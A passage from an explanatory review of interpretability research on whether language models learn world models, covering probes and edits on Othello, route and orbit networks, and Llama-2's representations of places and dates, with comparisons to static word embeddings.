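Fine-tuning can also add information that is mistaken for part of the original model. Internò and colleagues' networks predicted a simulated supernova badly, and probes found little sign of the target energy. Fine-tuning raised the correlation from 0.21 to 0.71, presumably because the network learned the task from the new examples. Vafa and colleagues' comparison with untrained networks guards against this mistake in Othello. Their transformer's Othello scores also changed little between 10 and 500 steps of fine-tuning, so gradual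 overwriting doesn't obviously explain its results. The scores of some other networks changed much more.

### Who supplies the bias?

Liu and colleagues did not build Newton's law into their network. Continuous coordinates and noisy training would suit many physical systems. The window of two positions is more specific, because it reflects a fact about Newtonian motion that the researchers already knew. Someone who chose the window to minimize prediction error would have picked a longer one and got a model of Kepler's ellipses.

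So the study rebuts the claim that transformers cannot learn a force-based model, but it leaves doubt about whether learning to predict leads to one. In this case, the model that predicted better had a less Newtonian representation. A scientist studying an unknown system would also not know which window to use or which quantities to probe for.

On the other hand, the long-window network did have a world model. If the star's mass is known, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, and the ellipse determines the velocity once the planet's position and direction along it are known. Either description is enough to predict the whole orbit. Newton's is more useful when conditions change, for instance if a second star arrives and the path is no longer an ellipse. Liu and colleagues suggest that a force-based network would handle such cases better, but they did not test this.

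Other researchers have looked for a bias that does not require knowledge of the domain. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that a transformer can look back at any earlier token, so training does little to make it summarise the past in one place. They added a second training task, in which a small extra network must predict the transformer's next activation from its current activation and the next token. The extra network can do this only if the current activation already contains the relevant information about the past.

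They tested the method on the random Manhattan routes and trained for six passes through the data, because the networks were still improving after one. In the table, the first row comes from the original taxi study, so the comparison with it is only approximate:

| Training | Compression | Valid routes with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|
| Next token, one pass | 0.50 | 74% |
| Next token, six passes | 0.65 | 85% |
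| Several tokens ahead, six passes | 0.64 | 95% |
| Next token and next activation, six passes | 0.71 | 95% |

Too little training apparently caused some of the original failure. Networks that handle detours better don't always score higher on compression. Training the network to predict several tokens ahead made it much better at handling detours without improving its compression score. A network using another method of predicting several tokens scored only 0.32 on compression but completed 87% of the routes with detours.

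Training a model to predict further ahead can also introduce errors. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, show this with a tiny network that learns two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. When they trained it only on the next step, it learned to go from A to C. When they also trained it to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened a connection from A to D because D also leads to E, although the step from A to D never occurs in the data. To discourage such shortcuts, they trained larger models to match their predicted activations to the ones that followed. On street networks, this raised the similarity between activations for different routes that had reached the same place and had the same destination from 0.32 to 0.38, compared with 0.22 for ordinary next-token training.

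None of these methods requires the designer to know the street map, so a useful bias need not be specific to a domain. The evidence from ordinary text is much weaker. Teoh and colleagues trained language models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web pages, and their method raised average accuracy on multiple-choice tests from 58.8% to at most 59.2%.

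## What do language models represent about places and dates?

Othello-GPT has to work out the board anew in every game, but a city's location is fixed, so a language model can learn it from training text and store it in its weights. A network that represents where cities are would therefore have at most a map, the second level on Andreas's scale. Places and dates are still useful for finding such a map in large models trained on ordinary text, because researchers can check the results against atlases and encyclopedias.

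### From a name to a coordinate

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, studied Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, and Pythia, a family of mostly smaller ones. They collected six sets of names and fitted linear probes to predict a location or date from each name. The table shows R² for the smallest and largest Llama-2 models, which have 7 billion and 70 billion weights:

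| Names | Number | What the probe predicts | R², 7 billion | R², 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
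| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Take "Los Angeles". The researchers ran the name through the network on its own and recorded the residual stream at its last token. In the smallest Llama-2 this is a list of 4,096 numbers, which the probe turns into a latitude and a longitude. To fit the probe, they chose the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where each row of A is the activation for one name and each row of Y holds the true coordinates. The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its examples.

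The test names were new to the probe, but the network had probably read about Los Angeles many times. In the Othello experiments, the test games were new to both the probe and the network. Success on left-out names therefore shows that the network stores many locations in a common format, but not that it can work out a location it hasn't learned.

The probes became more accurate through roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off. They were more accurate on larger models, and much more accurate on Llama-2 than on Pythia, perhaps because Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. Adding a hidden layer to the probes improved their accuracy only a little, unlike with the first Othello probes, so the coordinates were already in a linear form.

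Asking the 70-billion-parameter model for a place's latitude and longitude before giving the name barely changed the probe's accuracy, but putting ten random tokens before the name or writing it in capitals lowered it. For headlines, probes predicted the date best from a full stop added at the end, where the network may gather a summary of the sentence.

Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that their probe could score well even if the network contained no map. If the network represented only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country and no information about how countries lie relative to one another, a probe could still learn from its examples to add 46 degrees of latitude for France and subtract 25 for Australia. It would score well by putting every French place near the middle of France, but the information about where countries are would come from the probe's training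 rather than from the network.

To test for this, they trained the probe with one country left out at a time, then used it to predict the locations of places in that country. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The predictions tended to lie in the right direction from the centre of the training data, but not at the right distance. For boroughs of New York, the error rose from 0.26 to 0.43, which is close to chance. For historical figures from a missing century, it rose only from 0.115 to 0.119.

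Gurnee and Tegmark call the results for places weak evidence that the network represents geography itself. They acknowledge that the network might instead have a hierarchy of regions that cross national borders. They write that such representations "do not constitute a dynamic causal world model in their own right", but they consider them basic ingredients of one. They also experimented on individual neurons to see whether the network uses the information.

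### Maps from word counts

Long before large language models, researchers had recovered rough maps from simple word statistics. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, took the names of the 50 largest US cities and measured how similar their contexts were in newspaper text. They then arranged the cities on a plane so that names with similar contexts were close together. The cities' positions on the plane correlated with their real longitude and latitude. The result also held when they counted how often city names occurred together.

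The text does not determine the orientation of such a layout. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) points out that a map with north and south or east and west reversed would fit the text as well as the correct one. A probe fixes the orientation because the experimenter gives it places with known coordinates. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) reports a similar layout for Middle-earth from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*, so the method needs only a text with consistent geography.

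Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, compared early transformers with Word2Vec, which produces static word embeddings. These give each word one fixed vector, computed from the words it occurs with, so "bank" has the same vector beside "river" as beside "loan". They trained probes to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. With a small nonlinear probe, the average error was 2,612 kilometres for Word2Vec, 3,315 for the best transformer and 4,613 for GPT-2. With a linear probe, the best transformer did slightly better than Word2Vec, at 3,077 kilometres against 3,447. Probes trained on shuffled coordinates missed by about 7,000 to 8,000 kilometres, so all the models encoded some geographic information, though not much.

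Gurnee and Tegmark attribute that modest result to the small size of the transformers, the largest of which had 345 million weights. Llama-2 did give far more accurate results. But they did not test static embeddings on their own data, so it remained unclear how much of an R² of 0.9 could be achieved without a language model.

### The same probes without a network

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran that comparison on the worldwide places and the historical figures, keeping the original division into training and test names. He looked up the static embedding of each word in a name, averaged the vectors and fitted the same kind of linear probe to the average. Averaging discards word order, and no network processes the name. With three widely used sets of embeddings, R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

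To see how this can work, go back to Los Angeles. Barenholtz checked which common words have vectors similar to those of western and eastern place names. Western names were closer to "ucla", "purdue" and "anaheim", and eastern names to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a probe uses only a name's closeness u to "ucla" and its closeness b to "organising", and has learned from other places that

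longitude = 20 − 150u + 60b

If Los Angeles has u = 0.9 and b = 0.05, the calculation gives a longitude of −112 degrees, compared with a true value of about −118. Neither word contains a coordinate, and nothing in the calculation represents where Los Angeles is in relation to anything else. A real probe weighs 300 numbers instead of two, but it can also rely on writers' tendency to mention Californian places alongside Californian things.

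Many names make the task even easier because they include a state or province. About a quarter of the worldwide names originally ended with one, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed such names to the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that they wouldn't be reading the activation at the name of a state, but the new names still include the state.

Averaging word vectors misplaces Dallas County, Iowa, because the vector for "Dallas" mostly reflects the city in Texas, nearly 1,000 kilometres further south. A transformer can combine the words and recall the right county. To find out how much of Llama-2's advantage comes from identifying the place, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article its own static vector. The county and the city therefore have separate vectors. Training fits each vector to predict both the words around links to its article and the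 other articles it is linked with.

Not every name has such a vector, so the next table covers only the test names that do, about 6,000 places and 4,700 people:

| What the probe reads | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText word vectors, averaged | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 |
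| Wikipedia2Vec word vectors, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec vector for the article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

The article vectors predict year of death about as well as Llama-2. For places, they match Pythia's R², but Pythia's typical prediction is half as far from the correct location. R² squares the errors, so placing a few names on the wrong continent can offset many accurate predictions. Pythia probably makes more of these large errors because it has only the name to identify each place.

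### Countries, centuries and what lies within them

An R² of 0.9 does not require a detailed map. Barenholtz shows this by scoring a predictor that receives the true country of every place and answers with the average coordinates of that country's training places, so it gives the same answer for Marseille as for Lille. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama-2's. Most of the variation in the coordinates of the world's places is between countries, so a probe can get a high score by only sorting places into countries.

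To see how well the probes ordered places within each country, he subtracted the country's average from the predictions and the true coordinates, then correlated what was left. The correlations for latitude were 0.35 for Llama-2, 0.20 for Pythia and 0.06 for GloVe, and for longitude they were 0.23, 0.12 and 0.05. Llama-2 does best, but a correlation of 0.35 means that its probe often puts a country's northern towns south of its southern ones.

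But this understates what is in the activations. A probe is fitted to minimise its total error, and capturing differences within countries does little to reduce that error because they account for only about 4% of the variation in latitude. Barenholtz also removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear map could predict from a place's country, then fitted a new probe. The correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed whatever the static word vectors could predict, it was still 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2 carries a fair amount of information about where places lie within their countries, and averaged word vectors account for only part of it.

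The corresponding test for dates is less informative. A predictor that is given each person's century and answers with that century's average date has an R² of almost exactly 1, because the data cover nearly 3,000 years. No representation put people in a meaningful order within centuries, but one could hardly expect this when half of Llama-2's predictions are wrong by more than 84 years and many therefore fall in the wrong century. Placing people roughly among some thirty centuries is also a large part of what a timeline does, provided that the network itself represents the order of the centuries and the probe doesn't supply it.

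### What the transformer adds

The evidence from Llama-2 is stronger than the similar R² values suggest, because the model receives only a name and has to identify what it refers to. The average of the network's input vectors for a name's tokens, before any layer has processed them, gives an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as for static embeddings. By the 24th layer, both are 0.88, so the layers add a great deal. The greater length of the activations doesn't explain the increase, because R² was almost as high after Barenholtz reduced them to 300 numbers, the length of a static vector.

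But the article vectors have two advantages over Llama-2. Each one is already matched to the right place or person. They also come from Wikipedia, which supplied the place names and whose articles on towns and counties tend to link to others nearby. Barenholtz accepts that this makes the comparison unfair. He calls the vectors an "existence proof" that fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's success once the right entity is known.

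He argues that accurate probes and success on left-out names cannot distinguish a map from a rich set of associations, because static vectors produce both results. The evidence supports this claim, which is narrower than his title might suggest. He does not conclude that language models lack world models. The same objection is weaker against the Othello results, because the board depends on the order of the moves and editing the model's representation of the board changes its predictions.

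The comparison also leaves out the datasets on which larger models improved most. Barenholtz tested nothing larger than the 7-billion-weight Llama-2, and he did not run static embeddings on New York or the headlines. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion weights raised R² by 0.14 for New York and 0.18 for headlines, but by only 0.03 for worldwide places and 0.05 for historical figures. Static embeddings may do well on headlines, which often name people and events that were in the news for only a few months. New York would be a harder test because all its places share one city's vocabulary.

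### Leaving out a continent

If the network had a map in a simple linear form, a probe fitted to four continents should be able to locate places on the fifth. Barenholtz tested this by leaving out each continent in turn. R² was negative for every representation: −0.52 for latitude and −0.89 for longitude with GloVe, −0.03 and −0.68 with the article vectors, and −0.22 and −0.64 with Llama-2. When the Americas were left out, Llama-2's median error in longitude was about 150 degrees.

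Gurnee and Tegmark had found better-than-chance results when they left out a single country. The two findings are compatible, because a probe trained without France still has examples from Belgium, Spain and Switzerland and can place French names among them. A probe trained without the Americas has hardly any examples from the western half of the world, so it has to extrapolate far beyond them.

Dates gave a different result. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods and held out one at a time. R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but negative for all the static vectors he tested, including −0.27 for the article vectors that had matched Llama-2 on the ordinary test. These scores are low, but they suggest that the transformers arrange periods in a more orderly way than the static vectors do, a difference the ordinary test did not show.

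### Why word statistics resemble a map

The results on static vectors raise the question of why counts of words should contain geography in such a convenient form. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive an answer for simple embedding methods. Training gives words i and j vectors whose inner product is approximately

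wᵢ · wⱼ ≈ log( P(i, j) / P(i)P(j) )

where P(i, j) is the probability that the two words occur near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are their individual probabilities. The right-hand side is positive for words that occur together more often than chance would predict.

Now take the twelve months. In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. March and April have about the same relation as August and September. The inner products of the vectors then depend only on distance in the calendar, and Karkada and colleagues prove that the vectors must consist of waves. If m is the number of the month, the two largest components are proportional to

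cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12)

which place the months in order around a circle. Smaller components complete two, three or more cycles a year. Historical years work in a similar way, except that their curve has two ends.

The predicted shapes appeared in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of a 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2. For the 48 adjoining US states, the theory has no exact formula because the states aren't evenly spaced, but the largest components varied slowly across the map, as predicted. The match was not perfect. The curve for the Wikipedia embeddings had kinks at the years of the two world wars, because so many articles are about them. Gemma 2 processes years one digit at a time, and its activations were similar for years that end in the same digits, such as 1735 and 1835.

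The embeddings still arranged the months in a circle after Karkada and colleagues erased the statistics on how often each pair of months occurs together. Other words still carried the information. "Ski", for example, occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and a handful of such seasonal words was enough to restore the order.

This theory also explains why linear probes succeed, and it may explain why they fail on a continent left out of their training data. A weighted sum of slow waves can come close to a straight line over a limited range. The sine of an angle, for example, rises almost steadily from −60 to 60 degrees but falls after 90, so a line fitted to the first range would be badly wrong if extended past 90. A linear probe could fail in the same way even if the network represents places in perfect order along a curve. Failure on left-out continents is therefore evidence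 against a map with linear coordinates, but not against every kind of map.

Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn superficial statistics or coherent representations of the world. For places and dates, the models seem to learn both, because people write about nearby places and times together. The statistics of the text therefore have roughly the shape of a map or a calendar, and a network that learns them acquires that shape too.

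### Other models and fewer labels

A probe fitted to tens of thousands of labelled places may get some of its geography from the labels rather than from the model. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used far fewer labels. They studied commercial embedding models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI, which convert a passage into one vector for uses such as search. They made a north–south axis by subtracting the vectors of southern places from those of northern ones, then scored other places by how closely their vectors aligned with it.

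With only two pairs of places per axis, scores from a Google model correlated at 0.80 with latitude and 0.94 with longitude on a selected set of famous sites. The scores placed Stonehenge and Machu Picchu close to their true positions but the Statue of Liberty far from its own, perhaps because it has replicas around the world or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words. We would expect this kind of error if the scores reflected associations with the words in a name.

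The same method put the State of the Union addresses of 1988 to 2019 roughly in order. With three pairs of speeches to define the axis, a Voyage model ordered about nine in ten pairs of speeches correctly, and an OpenAI model about eight in ten. On newspaper articles from 2020 to 2025, the axis worked for dates between the examples that defined it but not for earlier or later ones. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that the models had picked up changes in what people write about, not a general axis of time. Dating a text by its contents is easier than recalling when a person died, so this result is weak evidence about the timeline in Llama-2.

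Barenholtz proposes tests in which the location of a place differs from what the words around it suggest. One such test could use a text that describes an invented town as 800 kilometres due north of Rome. The mention of Rome suggests Italy, but the town would be in Bavaria, Germany, near the Czech border. An average of word vectors would put it close to Rome. If a network had a map and could use it, a probe fitted only to real places should be able to read a position in Bavaria from the network's activations.

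## Does the model use what a probe can read?

A linear probe can turn Llama-2's activation for a city's name into a rough latitude and longitude. That doesn't show that the model relies on this information when it writes about the city. A network with two hidden units is enough to see why. Both units copy the input x, but the output y depends only on the first:

h₁ = x
h₂ = x
y = h₁

A probe on h₂ recovers x perfectly (R² = 1). But if x is 4 and an experimenter changes h₂ to 9, y is still 4. Changing h₁ to 9 makes y equal to 9. Probe scores can't be used to tell the two units apart, because both contain the same information.

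Editing a unit can show whether the output depends on it, but editing along a probe's direction is less conclusive. Suppose two units always hold the same value, and the output y copies only one of them. A probe fitted to both, with a small penalty on large weights, would give each a weight of about one half. Moving the activation along the probe's direction until the probe reads 9 changes both units to 9, so y becomes 9, although half of the edit went to a unit that the output ignores. A successful edit therefore shows only that the probe's direction overlaps with something the network uses.

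### Two meanings of "causal"

Critics often call probe results "correlational, not causal". This can mean that a representation has no effect on the model's output, or that it doesn't capture causes and effects in the world. If a forecaster has a detailed simulation of the atmosphere on her computer but never looks at it, the simulation captures the causes of rain but has no effect on her forecast. A forecaster who predicts rain whenever a barometer falls is using the barometer, even though it contains no account of why it rains.

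The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made both complaints in 2023, soon after Gurnee and Tegmark released their study of places and dates. He had little doubt about their results, but objected that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". He also pointed out that older methods had already recovered rough geography from word statistics, and that Gurnee and Tegmark's map puts a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic. These two points support neither complaint, because an inaccurate representation learned from word statistics can still affect what a model writes.

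Ernest Davis, a computer scientist whom Marcus consulted, proposed a test of whether the model uses the map. He would ask the model for the distance between a city that the probe misplaces and one that it places correctly. For example, if the probe put a town in Maine 1,000 kilometres too far east, a model that calculated distances from the probe's locations would give the distance to Chicago as about 2,500 kilometres, when it is really about 1,500. Davis said he would bet "very long odds" that the model doesn't calculate distances this way.

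But a correct answer would be hard to interpret. The model might have memorized the distance, or calculated it from some other record of the town's position. The mistake might also come from the probe, since it applies one formula to tens of thousands of places. Changing the represented location is a clearer test, because if the model uses that location, its answer should change in a predictable way.

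Ernest Davis also objected that the map treats longitude as a straight line from −180 to 180 degrees whose ends don't meet. Fiji and Samoa are about 10 degrees apart, but their longitudes are roughly 178 and −172, so a straight line would put them about 350 degrees apart. This is a limitation of the linear probe, and the network may arrange places differently.

Marcus's other examples require a model to do more than use the information it stores. He asks whether a language model could read a map of an invented world and work out whether a traveller between two countries must pass through a third. A network could use a stored latitude every time it names a city's country and still fail at this. Gurnee and Tegmark don't claim to have found a representation of causes in the world, and a map of where cities are wouldn't contain one. The disagreement about their study is therefore over whether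 the model uses the map.

### How much can a probe score show?

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang had already warned that a powerful probe can learn a task by itself. As a control task, they gave every word a random label and trained a probe to predict it from the network's activations. The network could not have learned these random labels, so any success had to come from the probe memorising them. They recommended probes that do well on the real task and badly on the control.

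Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy then showed that a network can encode sentence properties it doesn't need for its task. Control tasks can't detect this, because the information is in the network, as x is in h₂.

Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model uses a property by removing information about it from the model's representations. Their method, amnesic probing, fits a linear probe for the property, deletes the direction the probe reads, and repeats until no linear probe can recover the property. If the model's predictions hardly change, it probably wasn't using the property in that form. If they get worse, the result is less clear, because deleting a direction can also delete other information that lies along it. Editing the board state represented inside an Othello model is a more specific test, because the rules determine which moves should become legal or illegal.

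Even before any intervention, it helps to know how good a probe score is. Jin and Rinard's control, which changed the meanings of program instructions, addressed this for one kind of network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a more general method that places each score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what simple predictors can achieve from a limited description of the input. The ceiling is what anyone could achieve from the full input. Garg calls the gap between them the headroom, and calculates

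share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello, the limited description lists which squares have been played, by which player and how long ago. It describes the board as if no disc were ever flipped. Simple predictors using this description correctly labelled 81% of squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty". A perfect score is possible because the moves determine the board. A linear probe on Othello-GPT scored about 99%, achieving 92% of the possible improvement over the simple predictors, so the network represents the effects of flips. The linear probe for black and white scored only 74%, which is worse than ignoring flips.

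The result depends on the description. Garg points out that a description with approximate rules for flipping would raise the floor. The 92% therefore doesn't show whether the network computes the flips with a general procedure or with many local rules.

For places and dates, Garg's limited description was the spelling of the name, in the form of counts of two-, three- and four-character sequences. These can reveal a good deal, since many of the names include a state or province. The next table shows how well spelling alone did, and how much of the remaining headroom the Llama-2 probes recovered:

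| Names | R² from spelling | Share of headroom, 7 billion weights | Share of headroom, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 70% | 77% |
| Places in the United States | 0.46 | 63% | 75% |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 46% | 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 75% | 86% |
| *New York Times* headlines | 0.45 | 21% | 54% |

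Nobody can calculate how well a name could predict a location, so the ceiling here is 1 and the shares are approximate. Spelling alone predicts the locations of places around the world about as well as averaged static word embeddings do. For New York, the smaller model's probe does worse than spelling, and the larger model's score is within the margin of error. Many of the New York names include a borough or a number, so these scores are not evidence that either model has a map of the city.

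Garg also examined probes that Marks and Tegmark had fitted to Llama-2 to detect whether a statement is true. Wording alone predicted the truth of comparisons between numbers with 97% to 99% accuracy, so a high probe score on those statements is weak evidence that the probe detects truth. But when Marks and Tegmark trained probes on the number comparisons and tested them on Spanish–English translations, the probes were right 97% of the time, while a predictor trained on the wording of the comparisons did no better than chance on the translations. The probes' success on translations is therefore much harder to explain by wording than their high scores on number comparisons.

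Garg's method does not test whether a model uses what a probe reads. In the two-unit network, a probe on h₂ would recover all of the headroom even though h₂ has no effect on the output.

### Editing places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for evidence of use by searching for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. They found neurons that respond to where a place is or when a work appeared. One neuron's activity in the smallest Llama-2 had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Next-token training produced this neuron without any labels, which is evidence that the network learned the direction on its own, but the correlation doesn't show that the model uses it.

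They then held that neuron at a series of fixed values while the model completed prompts ending "was written in 19", where the next token should supply the decade. This changed the predicted decade for each of the three works they tested (a song, a film and a book). They ran the same test on nine other neurons from the same layer for comparison. The experiment shows that the neuron can influence the date the model predicts, but three famous works are a very small sample.

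In another experiment they set one neuron at a time to zero and listed the ten Wikipedia passages where the model's loss rose most. For one "space neuron", the largest rise was on the word "Europe" in a description of Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. The loss rose by 1.97, so the word's probability fell to about a seventh of its previous value. Most of the other passages also concerned Europe. For one of the time neurons, the list was mainly names of albums and singles from the early 1990s.

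These lists are hard to evaluate because a list of ten worst cases can be made for any neuron. Gurnee and Tegmark don't report the average effect or the corresponding lists for ordinary neurons. The examples would fit a neuron for a topic, such as 1990s pop music, as well as they fit one that records a point on a timeline.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tried to answer the objection that such findings are merely correlational. They gave GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, sentences of the form "*[city]* is located in the country of". Halfway through the network, they adjusted the activation at the city's name in small steps, as in the first Othello edits, until a probe read a location closer to the true one or further from it.

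Edits towards the true location raised the model's accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while edits away from it lowered accuracy by about 50 points, to almost zero. The model therefore started at about 50%, which left many wrong answers to correct, although Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the model was already close to the best it could do. Some of the wrong answers may have had nothing to do with geography, because the scoring looked only at the first token and would have counted "the" before "United States" as an error. Still, edits towards the true location put the correct country in the model's top five guesses only 0.35 points more often. If the model worked out countries from coordinates, better coordinates should have helped more.

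The large effect in the other direction is not very informative either. Unlike edits towards a location, edits away from one have no natural stopping point. After 80 steps, the activation may have been unlike anything the later layers normally receive, and the model could have failed for that reason alone. Random changes of the same size would have been a useful comparison, but Chen and colleagues don't report one for this task.

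They did compare their edits with random noise in a different task, in which a separate classifier predicted the country from GPT-Neo's final layer. Noise did not change the classifier's accuracy, while edits away from the true location reduced it, so the direction of the change mattered.

In their most informative test, which also used the classifier, they edited the activation for Tokyo so that the probe read the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and its scores for Japan, China and South Korea fell, as we would expect if it relied partly on location. But the scores changed too little to alter its answer, so most of what identified Tokyo as Japanese must have been elsewhere in the activation.

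Chen and colleagues' results support the claim that the directions a probe finds for location have some influence on which country a language model's activations indicate. Their conclusion, that language models learn and use an internal model of space, is stronger than these results support.

### Moving an object or saying a word

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied positions that a model can get only from its prompt. They gave a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and looked for a direction in its activations for each of six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind.

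If the model represented space with three axes, "left" and "right" should point in opposite directions, and "above" plus "left" should point the same way as "diagonally above and left". In the full activations, "left" and "right" were about 15 degrees from being exact opposites, but "above" and "below" were 63 degrees off, and "in front" and "behind" were 84 degrees off. Sums such as "above" plus "left" missed the diagonal directions by about 67 degrees. The fit was much better after Tehenan and colleagues reduced the activations to a few dimensions, where the average error for diagonals in a plane was 6 degrees. The activations therefore have some spatial structure, but it makes up only part of what distinguishes these words.

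To test for use, they added one of the directions to the activation at the last token, then asked the model where the object was. They ran 100 tests for each relation and counted a success when the answer contained the intended word:

| Direction added | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

The overall success rate was 74.3%. Tehenan and colleagues think "in front" did badly because the phrase is spread over several tokens. That doesn't explain "behind", which is a single word and did far worse.

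A bigger problem is that the successful edits may have made the model more likely to output "below" without changing its representation of where the cup is. The directions come from sentences containing words such as "above" and "below", and the researchers added them just before the model had to produce one of those words. The main text also reports no comparison with random directions.

To separate these possibilities, a researcher could give the model "The cup is above the table", add the direction for "below", and ask where the *table* is in relation to the cup. The model should answer "above" if the edit changed its representation of the cup's position, and "below" if the edit only made that word more likely.

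The Othello edits pass a test of this kind, because changing one disc altered the network's predictions for other squares almost exactly as the rules require. None of the experiments on places and dates tested an equally specific consequence, and most found much smaller effects.

One experiment on a general-purpose model comes closer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model writing a rhyming couplet activates features for possible rhyme words just before it begins the second line. When researchers suppressed the planned word or inserted a different one, the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. This is good evidence that the model uses a plan, but the plan concerns the text rather than the world the text describes.

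### When edits mislead

Part of the difficulty is that an edit produces an activation that no real input produced. A small edit may have no visible effect, while a large one can push the activation outside its normal range and spoil the output, whatever the direction represents. The right strength can also vary within one network. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, edited a chess-playing transformer and found that they had to reduce the strength exponentially as the list of moves grew longer to keep the output coherent.

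Whether an edit succeeds also depends on the method. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) compared two ways of editing a chess network's internal representation of the board. Edits with linear probes succeeded 88% of the time and edits with sparse autoencoders 41%, judged by the probability of legal moves. In the maze networks, sparse autoencoders had worked where linear probes mostly failed. A failed edit may therefore mean only that the experimenter chose the wrong method.

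Edits can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that an edit can switch on a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. To see how, add a third unit to the toy network. It is 0 for every real input, but the output would respond to it if it changed:

y = h₁ + 2h₃

The output still ignores h₂. Now an experimenter runs the network on the inputs 4 and 9, and copies values from the second run into the first:

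| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Input 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Input 4, with h₂ and h₃ copied from input 9 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Input 4, with only the sum h₂ + h₃ copied from input 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 9 |

In the last row, the experimenter treats h₂ + h₃ as a single direction and moves the activation along it until the sum is 9, which changes each unit by 2.5. The output changes to 9, exactly as if the network stored x in that direction. But neither unit normally contributes to the output. The direction carries information about x only because it includes h₂, which has no effect on the output, and moving along it changes the output only because it includes h₃, which is normally inactive. Copying both units in full reveals this, because the output stays at 4.

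Checking the size of the edit would not help, because the last row's edit moves the activation by about 3.5 units, less than the 5 units between the natural values of h₂. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes the same point about such edits in general.

Makelov and colleagues found the effect in GPT-2 on a task that requires choosing between two names. Editing one direction in an MLP reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Replacing the MLP's entire activation, which includes that direction, instead increased the preference by 8%. However, this comparison is an imperfect test. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a direction Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine also had a larger effect than replacing the whole activation around it. Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful.

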